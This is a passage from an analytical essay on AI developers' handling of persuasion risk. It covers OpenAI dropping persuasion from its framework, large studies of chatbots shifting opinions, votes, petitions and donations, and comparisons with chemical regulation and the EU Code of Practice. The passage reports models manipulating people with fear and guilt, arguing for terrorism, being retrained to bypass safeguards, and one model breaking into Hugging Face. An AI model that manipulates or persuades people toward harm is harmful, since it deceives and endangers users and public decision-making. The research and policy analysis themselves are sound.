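The evidence that cost influenced OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is indirect. OpenAI said it revised the framework partly because it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. Studies that recruit participants, have them talk to a model and question them again later are hard to run at that pace. But OpenAI kept some very expensive methods for its tracked domains, including laboratory studies in biology and assessments by outside experts, and the document doesn't connect persuasion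 with cost. If OpenAI will pay for laboratory studies of biological risks but not for surveys on persuasion, it has already decided that persuasion matters less.

Critics most readily cited competition as the explanation. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure drives the company's decisions more than safety does. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks, spoke of a race to the bottom. Both were reacting to a different change, a new clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones.

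There is a reasonable case for extending the charge to persuasion. Mowshowitz noted that comparable frameworks at other companies left it out, so in early 2025 OpenAI was under a restriction that its rivals had not accepted. That restriction could also have cost OpenAI business. A developer can block questions about growing viruses and annoy few customers, but helping people write convincingly is a large part of what a chatbot is for. A High rating would have held up a flagship product until OpenAI found a way to make it less convincing.

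However, as far as outsiders can tell, the rule had not delayed any model, so dropping it brought no immediate advantage. The new clause also already let OpenAI respond to careless rivals without deleting a domain. It allows lower safeguards only if the overall risk does not meaningfully increase, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its protection stays above the rival's. OpenAI may have feared competition over future models, but nobody has produced documents or testimony showing that this influenced the decision.

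Political pressure is the explanation with the weakest evidence. Testing whether a model changes people's political opinions is awkward for a company that wants to look neutral, since any result could lead someone to accuse it of building a propaganda machine. Krishna called AI's persuasive power in politics "still a contested issue". OpenAI was also not alone in giving the subject lower priority that spring. Goldman and Kahn reported that a draft of the European Union's code of practice had changed testing for disinformation and threats to democracy from mandatory to voluntary, and that some members of the European Parliament objected. But none of the critics they quoted blamed political pressure, and OpenAI kept its ban on campaigning, the rule most likely to annoy politicians.

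The severity judgement remains the best-supported explanation, because OpenAI gave it and it accounts for persuasion's absence from both lists. The practical obstacles may have made that judgement easier to reach, though missing tests would still be only a contributing factor. If a company cannot measure the upper levels of a danger, finds the lower levels useless for decisions and would lose a product if the threshold were crossed, its staff have little reason to dispute a colleague's view that the danger doesn't belong in the framework.

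### The rewrite announced in 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the decision to models that were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Constantin names two events behind the decision, the finding that Astra might be Critical for cyberattack and the break-in at Hugging Face by an unreleased model during testing. Neither event was related to persuasion. OpenAI said it would involve outside organisations in the revision.

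In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no models with Critical capabilities and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. When Astra reached it in September 2026, OpenAI still had to judge the model under the 2025 text. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI set out early guidelines for documenting safety before large training runs and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. A November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes isolating models during research, testing their alignment, blocking misuse and monitoring.

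As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version. Until it does, the 2025 text, which excludes persuasion, remains in effect.

It is also unclear who inside OpenAI would argue for putting it back. In 2023 that was the Preparedness team's job. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

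Meanwhile, OpenAI has rewritten the Model Spec, one of the documents to which it moved persuasion. The version of 29 October 2026 rests on five values, including human agency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, this means helping users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports new principles meant to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act. Users and developers may ask a model to argue from a particular point of view, but the model should not adopt one merely because it infers that the user wants to hear it.

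These are sensible rules against manipulation by a model that follows them, though OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully do so. Having such rules gives a developer little information about how persuasive the model could be when used by someone who has bypassed them. The 2023 tests were meant to measure this by using versions of the model with the safeguards removed.

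## What studies of AI persuasion found and what developers did with them

Other researchers continued to study persuasion after OpenAI decided to stop tracking it. Between mid-2025 and late 2026, academics, a British government institute, Google DeepMind and others published tests of AI models with about 100,000 participants in total. This makes persuasion a good test of the loop's step from missing evidence to missing plans. If developers had no plans because they had no evidence, the new evidence should have led to some.

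These tests measure different quantities, which people often confuse. A model's *persuasive ability* is how much it can influence people when instructed to. Its *propensity* is how often it tries, whether or not anyone has asked it to. *Harm at scale* is the damage to elections, savings or public health once many people are talking to such models. Developers define their thresholds by harm at scale, but nearly all the experiments measure ability or propensity.

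### Political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models that the researchers had told to argue for a set position, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. Across versions of the experiment, they moved opinions an average of 9.4 points further than the control.

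A model told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found little gain from tailoring, but interactive messages in their American studies were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

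Claims did not have to be accurate to persuade people. The researchers' checks rated 81% of all claims accurate, but accuracy fell as the models became more persuasive. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% otherwise. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

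OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion in August 2024. Hackenburg and colleagues compared that month's version with the version of 27 March 2025, which differed only in the training done after the main training run. The newer version shifted people's views 3.5 points more. The researchers estimated that this was a larger gain than a developer would get by training a model with a hundred times the computing power of the largest ones then available. Less than three weeks after the newer version appeared, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, which no longer requires the company to measure such an increase.

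People outside large companies can also build persuasive models. The researchers trained one model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose among at least twelve candidate replies from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly that of the August 2024 GPT-4o. Safeguards on the largest models would not prevent this.

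### Voters

An opinion on transport policy may be easier to shift than a vote. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could change people's views of candidates in real elections. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), support for the candidate the model argued for rose by two to three points out of 100. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

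Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote that day. In the United States, support for a candidate was 2 to 3 percentage points higher among people whose chatbot argued for that candidate than among people whose chatbot argued for the opponent. The gap was 8 to 10 points in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland, where the team repeated the experiment around the 2025 elections. These gaps overstate what one campaign could achieve because they combine the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides. Between the start and end of the chat, the pro-Harris model raised her share by 2.1 points and the pro-Trump model raised his by 1.4.

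In Canada, the researchers told some models to avoid facts and evidence. The model arguing for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, gained him 2.5 points under that instruction, compared with 7.2 without it. Vargiu and Nai point out that relying on facts had a drawback, since across countries the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates.

### Debating champions and professional canvassers

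OpenAI's 2023 risk levels depended on how models compared with human persuaders, and a model can move opinions by nine points and still be no better than a good campaigner. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first published in June 2026, made this comparison. The work came from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI. Participants chatted by text with either a model or a human who was trying to persuade them, and the researchers did not say which. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

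In most groups, the best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion beyond the neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
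| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they used more facts and came within 4.1 points of the AI, but the researchers could not rule out that the coaching had no effect on the debaters' persuasiveness.

The AI normally wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater needed a minute and a half to write 54. It lost its lead only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, and then it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Under those limits, the number of checkable claims in its conversations dropped from about 37 to 12. The models' advantage therefore probably comes from saying far more in the same time, not from arguing better than a champion sentence for sentence.

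That explanation is also a reason to be cautious about the size of the lead. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, and the humans could not type while waiting for a reply, so a canvasser with a folder of prepared answers would have been faster. The persuaders were also strangers to their audience, and a friend or family doctor might do much better.

### Signatures and donations

People who report a changed opinion may never act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK in which a model asked people to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. The share who signed was higher than among people who had a neutral chat,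 by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 points in the other.

Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the chatbot's effect on opinions was almost unrelated to its effect on signatures (correlation 0.05). Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, though it still added 16 points. The models changed opinions mostly among people who disagreed and won signatures mostly from people who were already sympathetic.

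A developer that measured only opinions could approve the model that is best at getting people to act. Opinion measures would be a poor guide to fraud, for example, because a victim can send money without forming any new beliefs about the world.

The donation experiment gives the closest comparison between AI and professional persuaders. In this last of the experiments with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The experiment involved a small sum and a good cause, and researchers cannot ethically repeat it with a fake charity and someone's savings.

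### Google DeepMind's tests of manipulation

In all of these experiments, a changed mind counts as success, however the model achieved it. Google DeepMind tried to separate manipulation from fair argument in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India.

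Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden aim. For one group, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. For another, they gave it only the aim and told it not to deceive. A comparison group read cards that argued for one side. The researchers recorded changes in participants' beliefs and whether they would commit money or sign up for something. The investment funds, supplements and non-profits were fictitious.

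The study measures a model's propensity to manipulate separately from its ability to do so. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when it was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Yet the model was often no more successful with those instructions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, and attacks on an outside group with more. These are correlations, so the model may have turned to fear and guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

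The model had its largest effects on investment decisions and its smallest on supplements, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. Participants in India differed from those in the UK and the United States on nearly every measure. Much of this research tests persuasion only on British politics. A company that does the same will learn little about how persuasive its model is when it gives financial advice in India.

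These results are hard to compare with the others because the comparison groups differ. Google compared its model with one-sided cards, which also persuade people, while the Oxford researchers compared theirs with a neutral chat. An effect that is small in Google's design could be large in the Oxford design.

### Tests with simulated people

Studies with thousands of participants are slow and expensive, so some testers have a second model play the listener. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk report from Shanghai AI Lab, describes a persuasion test in which the model under study plays an influencer and OpenAI's o4-mini always plays a voter. Over several rounds, the influencer pushes the voter towards a randomly chosen side, and the voter then states a final opinion. Nearly all the models succeeded more than half the time, and more capable models succeeded more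 often.

The ranking is more informative than the 50% figure. The models can be compared because they all tried to persuade the same voter, played by o4-mini, but the success rate depends on how easily o4-mini is persuaded, and nobody knows how that compares with a person. The ranking may not hold for people either, since Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among models that developers had post-trained with their own methods.

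*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures only a model's propensity to attempt persuasion, not whether the listener changes its mind. The model is asked to argue for something to a simulated listener, and another model judges whether it tried. The 600 topics range from the claim that cake is better than pie to recruitment for terrorism. Using simulated listeners avoids exposing people to the arguments.

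Companies had trained their models to refuse direct requests for help with a crime, but many models would still try to persuade someone else to commit one. In August 2025, even the cautious Claude 4 Opus tried to persuade in around 30% of cases on the most harmful topics. A version of GPT-4o that researchers had retrained to bypass its safeguards almost never refused.

Six months later, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to persuade on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, up from 35% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro made attempts about 90% of the time when set to reason briefly before answering, and about 25% when set to reason at length.

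A model is dangerous only if it is effective at persuasion and is either willing to attempt it or can be made willing. Kowal and colleagues still argue for measuring attempts because even a tiny success rate would be serious on a topic like terrorism, and no ethical experiment could detect it.

### The dispute over how much this matters

Several groups went back to their participants later, and the effects had faded.

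| Study | Effect at the time | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: opinions after a chat with GPT-4o | Shift in opinion against a control group | 36% to 42% of it after one month |
| Lin and colleagues: support for a US candidate | 2 to 3 points | About a third after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: opinions after a chat with AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
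| The same study: opinions after a chat with a human persuader | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too small to tell from zero |
| The same study: donations | AI ahead of canvassers by 14.7 pence in the pound | No detectable lead after about 4.5 months |

A 1.9-point shift is arguably modest for the best persuaders yet tested. The researchers respond that people may talk to chatbots many times, but nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The follow-up also reached only about two-thirds of the original participants, although they found that people who had talked to a human were as likely to return as those who had talked to the AI.

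How much fading matters depends on the harm. A campaign that talks to voters in June will have lost most of its effect by November, but one that talks to them on the eve of the election will not. A fraudster needs the victim's belief to last only until the payment goes through. For harms that need only brief persuasion, the petition results are a better guide than the ten-month follow-up.

The other main doubt is whether people would have these conversations at all. The participants were paid, and in the election experiments they knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out. Vargiu and Nai add that real voters hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them. In the 2025 experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average. The chats held their attention, but the experiments don't show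 that anyone would start one unpaid. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns now reportedly use AI to text back and forth with voters, and that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (May 2025) combined two survey experiments with a simulation that included the cost of reaching people. It estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for conventional methods. It concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracies, because reaching people at scale is hard, but that the risk would grow with chatbot use. A saving of a quarter to a half is far from the disaster that OpenAI's framework describes. But models have become more persuasive since the paper appeared, and the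 estimate covers only voters.

The American election results suggest how many chats a campaign would need. If a chat raises a candidate's share by 2.1 points, winning 10,000 votes takes about 470,000 chats, or 1.4 million if only a third of the effect lasts until polling day. An opponent with the same technology could win many of those votes back. A gain of 10,000 votes could still decide a close election, but a small group could not achieve it without access to a very large audience.

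None of these studies measures harm at scale, and experiments of this kind can't, because that would require following whole populations, some with persuasive AI and some without.

### What changed because of the evidence

FAR.AI's work is the clearest case of a result changing a developer's behaviour. In 2025, Kowal and colleagues told Google that Gemini would argue for terrorism and other extreme causes. Google quickly started work on the problem, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less likely to argue for such causes. FAR.AI had no capability threshold to point to, but Google's own policies for Gemini served the same purpose. Some of the worst cases broke those policies, so nobody had to decide whether the result was bad enough to act on.

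The repair did not last. Gemini 3 Pro was worse than the model Google had corrected, and harmful attempts had risen and fallen sharply from one Gemini release to the next. One finding can lead to a repair, but keeping the problem fixed requires testing every release against a set limit.

Google had done more about persuasive ability. It had already set a threshold for harmful manipulation when it tested Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the methods of the ten-thousand-person study as the foundation for those tests. The planned response and the evidence developed together, as one would expect in a domain that is now outside the loop of neglect.

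Even so, a threshold needs a good enough test. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more than earlier models did, but that it had seen no evidence that the model was more successful at manipulation. Kowal and colleagues object that on one measure, the odds of changing someone's belief had more than doubled compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study had too few participants to distinguish a doubling from chance. Kowal and colleagues conclude that the new model is probably both more willing to manipulate people and better at it. This conclusion goes a little far, because the wide error bars are also consistent with no change, but they are right that the test was inadequate.

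Suppose a test with too few participants would detect a dangerous increase only 30% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. If a developer initially puts the chance of danger at 10%, a clean result lowers it only to about 7.6%. The developer can truthfully report that it found no evidence of an increase, but readers will find that far more reassuring than they should. The larger study of March 2026 does not show whether there was an increase, because it compared Gemini 3 Pro with information cards and not with its predecessor.

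The UK AI Security Institute also took a small step in response to the evidence. It does not let researchers share most transcripts of persuasive conversations, both because they contain personal data and because anyone could use conversations labelled by how well they worked to train a persuasive model. The 2026 paper supports the second concern by citing the 2025 experiments, in which such data made a small open model much more persuasive. The institute could act at once because it controlled the data and lost little by withholding it.

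Microsoft and xAI both added manipulation to their frameworks in 2026, but xAI cited the European Union's code of practice as its basis. The rules that Vargiu and Nai drew up to match the findings remain proposals. They include openness about what developers train models to do, disclosure when a person is talking to AI, and limits on political outreach.

### A result with nothing to compare it with

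Suppose an executive learns that the company's model beats champion debaters by 4.6 points, but nobody has written down whether a gap of 2, 5 or 20 points should cause concern. A colleague who wants to delay the release can stress that none of the hundreds of people tested outdid the AI, while another who wants to ship can stress that the effect had mostly disappeared within ten months. Both describe the study accurately. The meeting reaches no decision, so the release goes ahead by default.

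A biology team would already have a threshold. People might disagree about whether the model had reached it, but someone would have to answer before the model shipped.

More experiments of the same kind would not remove the difficulty, because OpenAI's framework measures harm in deaths and dollars, while the studies measure persuasion in points on a scale, signatures and pence. Converting between them requires assumptions about how many people a persuader can reach, how often, and how hard its opponents push back. The cost estimate of May 2025 is a rare attempt to do this. Until a developer chooses such assumptions, every persuasion result will seem to fall short of severe harm.

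By July 2026, researchers had published nearly all of the experiments described here, but Anthropic had by then replaced its objection that persuasion was poorly understood with a standard of global catastrophe, which none of the experiments could meet.

OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025, before any of these studies appeared. A model that beats world-champion debaters and professional fundraisers, at least in text, is clearly more persuasive than a typical stranger, the 2023 framework's benchmark for the Medium level. The experiments included two of OpenAI's own models, and the 2023 framework would at least have required the Safety Advisory Group to decide whether either had reached High.

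## Laws that require testing before there is evidence of harm

None of the persuasion studies obliged developers to say how much persuasive ability is too much. A law can require developers to set that limit, and to test for a danger that nobody has yet shown to be serious. But a law can also make neglect self-reinforcing, as American law on industrial chemicals did for forty years.

### The Toxic Substances Control Act

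Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 so that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could control dangerous chemicals. The Act did not require companies to test the chemicals they sold. If the EPA wanted test results, it had to issue a formal rule for the chemical. To justify the rule, it had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that companies made so much of it that many people would come into contact with it. It also had to find that the existing data were inadequate.

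The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Chemical Regulation* explains that the EPA had to demonstrate that a chemical posed certain risks before it could ask for information on the chemical's toxicity. Companies had to notify the EPA before selling a new chemical, but they did not have to test it unless a test rule applied, and GAO found in 2005 that they rarely tested voluntarily.

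By official counts, few chemicals were tested. According to GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990), the EPA and a committee of federal agencies had chosen less than 1% of more than 60,000 chemicals for testing, and the EPA had complete data for six. A year later, GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991) reported test results for 22 chemicals, of which the EPA had assessed 13 and concluded that three were dangerous. In 2006 GAO reported that, of the 62,000 chemicals already in commerce when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, the agency had required tests of fewer than 200. At that rate, requiring tests of all of them would take more than 8,000 years.

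Three dangerous chemicals out of 13 is a high proportion, but the EPA mostly ordered tests where it already had some reason to worry, so that proportion doesn't show how many of the untested chemicals were harmful.

Through its voluntary High Production Volume Challenge, the EPA got data on about 2,800 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year, about fourteen times as many chemicals as it had reached by compulsion. But the industry had not agreed to supply data for more than 200 other high-volume chemicals.

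This loop was shorter than the one among AI developers, who may skip a test because they have no plan for the result. The EPA had staff who wanted the results and some legal power to act on them, but it needed some evidence of risk before it could require testing. Restricting a chemical was also hard, because the EPA first had to establish that it posed an unreasonable risk. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the agency's ban on asbestos, one of the best-studied poisons in the world, partly because the agency had not shown that the ban was the least burdensome option.

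Congress required suspicion of harm before testing because most of the 62,000 chemicals were probably harmless in the amounts people encountered, and a full set of animal tests for each would have cost a great deal. This put into law the rule that testers should spend their effort where a result could matter. The requirement failed because the suspicion often had to come from tests that nobody had run.

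### The 2016 amendment and REACH

Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016 to let the EPA order tests directly, without writing a rule or first finding a risk, when it needs the results to set priorities or assess a chemical. The EPA must also decide on every new chemical before a company may sell it, and keep at least 20 high-priority older chemicals under assessment at any time.

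The amendment removed the legal obstacle, but the work is still slow. HSToday puts the number of active chemicals at more than 40,000. The EPA has about three years for each assessment, so at the minimum pace of 20 at a time, assessing them all would take about 6,000 years, though it can set aside those it considers low priority. The EPA's best-known result is a 2024 ban on chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported, which came 33 years after the court decision.

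The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, follows the principle "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical each year must register it and supply safety data, even if no regulator suspects harm. The data requirements grow with the tonnage. By the last registration deadline, in May 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances.

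That is not directly comparable with the EPA's 200, because a REACH registration can rely on old studies or on results for similar chemicals, while the EPA was ordering new tests. German regulators also checked the registrations for high-volume chemicals and found that about a third fell short of the requirements. So a duty to supply data can end the loop quickly, but somebody has to check what companies send in.

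### Manipulation in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act resembles REACH more than the American law of 1976. Since 2 August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU have had to document them. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most advanced models, must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, without requiring anyone to show that the model is dangerous.

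The Act does not specify which dangers to test for. A Code of Practice does, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they are complying. According to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter on EU regulation, the Code had 29 signatories in February 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies that do not sign, such as Meta, must show compliance another way.

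Independent experts wrote the Code in several rounds. The first draft, in November 2024, had an entry on large-scale persuasion and manipulation that also covered disinformation and election interference. The experts described the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as a work in progress and took comments on it until 15 January. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, listed harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories always had to assess. Broader risks to democracy and fundamental rights had moved to a list that signatories only had to consider, and members of the European Parliament objected to that change in the spring.

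The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. The four risks are still there:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation means enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition specifically includes manipulation through multi-turn conversations and cases where people cannot reasonably detect the influence.

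The persuasion studies support the emphasis on conversations but give little support for the emphasis on personalised targeting. People also changed their minds when they knew that an AI was trying to persuade them, so a developer that looked only for hidden influence would miss much of the effect.

The definition sets no minimum for deaths or financial damage, so a stolen election would count, although it would be hard to fit into the severity threshold of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) still found the wording too abstract and wanted the drafters to name concrete threats to elections, such as vote suppression. The criticism is fair, because developers left to identify the threats themselves may pick the ones that are easiest to handle.

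### What a signatory must do

For most dangers, a signatory first decides whether its model poses a systemic risk at all. It can skip that question for manipulation because the answer is fixed in advance. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts it in a summary of the Code, providers must always assess the four specified risks. The rest of the work goes in this order:

1. The signatory writes scenarios in which manipulation does large-scale harm.
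2. It gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, for instance from published studies, expert interviews, forecasts or surveys of vulnerable groups.
3. It tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended tests that might reveal something unexpected.
4. It models how the harm could come about and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be as simple as "moderate".
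5. It compares the result with *risk tiers*, which are the Code's equivalent of capability thresholds. The signatory must define them in terms of what a model can do, make them measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached.
6. It goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards and assess the risk again, and if necessary withhold, restrict or recall the model.

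The signatory must also say in advance which safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far. The Code therefore requires a test and a planned response together, so neither has to wait for the other. This rule would produce both in the earlier example, where neither a test nor a sketched response was worth doing alone but the two were worth doing together.

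The Code lets a signatory use different criteria if it finds tiers unsuitable, except for the four specified risks. Manipulation is one of these, so a signatory cannot avoid using tiers by arguing that it is hard to measure, which was the unnamed researcher's defence of OpenAI in 2025.

The duty is weaker than it looks in two respects. First, signatories choose their own tiers, so a company could set its only unreached tier at a model that can persuade almost anyone to do almost anything, and no test result would come close to it. Second, a developer may treat an older model as a "safe reference model" if it was on the market before the Code appeared, the developer knows it well and nothing else suggests that its risks are unacceptable. A new model that is as safe as the reference is exempt from some duties, such as giving outside evaluators free access. Developers had at least tested their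 older models for biological weapons risks. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was released early enough to meet the date condition and was markedly more persuasive than its predecessor, but OpenAI had by then almost stopped tracking persuasion.

The cost should be bearable. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to carry out these steps. Assessing four fixed risks at 15 companies is far less work than testing 62,000 chemicals, although a persuasion study with thousands of participants is expensive even for one company.

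### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet these duties and California's. The framework covers the Code's four risks, including manipulation, which returns to an OpenAI framework thirteen months after the company dropped persuasion from its voluntary one. OpenAI treats manipulation differently from the other three risks.

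| Risk | Published tiers | Does OpenAI estimate its probability and severity? | How settled the approach is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Yes | OpenAI uses the tiers to make decisions |
| CBRN weapons | Three, for biological and chemical threats | Yes | OpenAI is still developing its threat models for nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Loss of control | Three | Yes | Exploratory, except for AI self-improvement |
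| Harmful manipulation | None | Not yet | Exploratory |

The subsection on manipulation is three sentences long. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory because the risk area is new. It says "this risk tier" may change substantially, but doesn't describe a tier. It believes that monitoring after release and other system-wide measures may address these risks better than testing the model before release.

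OpenAI has a point about influence operations. A covert campaign needs many accounts, a target and a way to reach people. Testing a model reveals none of these, but investigators who watch how customers use it can see a hundred accounts posting the same argument.

The argument is much weaker for other kinds of manipulation. Monitoring works only where OpenAI can see the conversation, so it would not detect manipulation by a stolen model. It is also poor at finding harm in chats that break no rules. OpenAI defines manipulation mainly as influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, which monitoring handles best. The Code's definition also includes manipulating a single high-stakes decision-maker, which might take only one account and a few conversations.

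Monitoring also starts late. In the earlier example, a dangerous model cost 55 if a perfect test caught it before release, and 75 if the developer learned of the danger from misuse after a quarter of the harm had happened. If one model in ten is dangerous, testing first saves 2 per model, twice the cost of the test. If monitoring noticed the danger only half the time, testing first would save 3.25 per model. Real tests of manipulation are far from perfect, so the true saving would be smaller, but it would have to fall by more than half before monitoring alone was the better choice.

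OpenAI's reasoning is a variant of the loop. In the original version, a test looks pointless because no response exists. OpenAI has a response, monitoring, but applies it to every model, so a test could not change it. That reasoning holds only if OpenAI has no other options. A very persuasive model might justify closer monitoring, a smaller release or a delay, and the company can't choose among these without some idea of how persuasive the model is.

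The newness of the risk doesn't explain the missing tiers either. OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, but it published them with examples. The four persuasion levels it wrote in 2023 could have served as a first draft. By May 2026, Akbulut and colleagues had published a way to test for harmful manipulation, using experimental software whose code is public.

More likely, OpenAI built the document largely by applying parts of the Preparedness Framework. The cyber tiers closely follow that framework's thresholds, including the one for attacks on reasonably hardened targets, but OpenAI had no current threshold for manipulation to carry over. If so, the April 2025 decision still affected what the company could tell a regulator a year later, which is one of the clearer signs of self-reinforcement here.

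OpenAI runs automated tests before release to see whether a model may have crossed a threshold, and as a precaution it has sometimes treated a model as past one when it could not rule that out. Neither practice can work for manipulation, which has no threshold.

As written, the public text does not meet the Code's requirement for measurable tiers. But it only summarizes the framework that OpenAI must give the EU's AI Office in full, and the full version might contain a tier. The odd reference to "this risk tier" could refer to that tier, or it could equally be left over from an earlier draft. Since OpenAI writes that it is "still in the early stages" of deciding how to assess manipulation, any unpublished tier is probably rudimentary.

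### Other companies under the same duty

Google had a threshold before it had to account for one to a regulator. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold "exploratory", the word OpenAI uses for its own approach. Still, a company that runs a weak test against a provisional threshold can improve both the test and the threshold.

Microsoft also has thresholds for manipulation, while xAI tests for it but has no specific safeguard. Anthropic has signed the Code, but its public policy still has no threshold for manipulation. Like OpenAI, it may have disclosed more to the AI Office than to the public.

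The same duty has therefore led to responses ranging from a threshold with human studies to a short paragraph. Some of this difference arose because Google was already studying manipulation before the Code. But xAI added the domain only after the Code was in force, and OpenAI brought it back in a document it wrote to comply, neither in response to a new finding of its own.

### California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act

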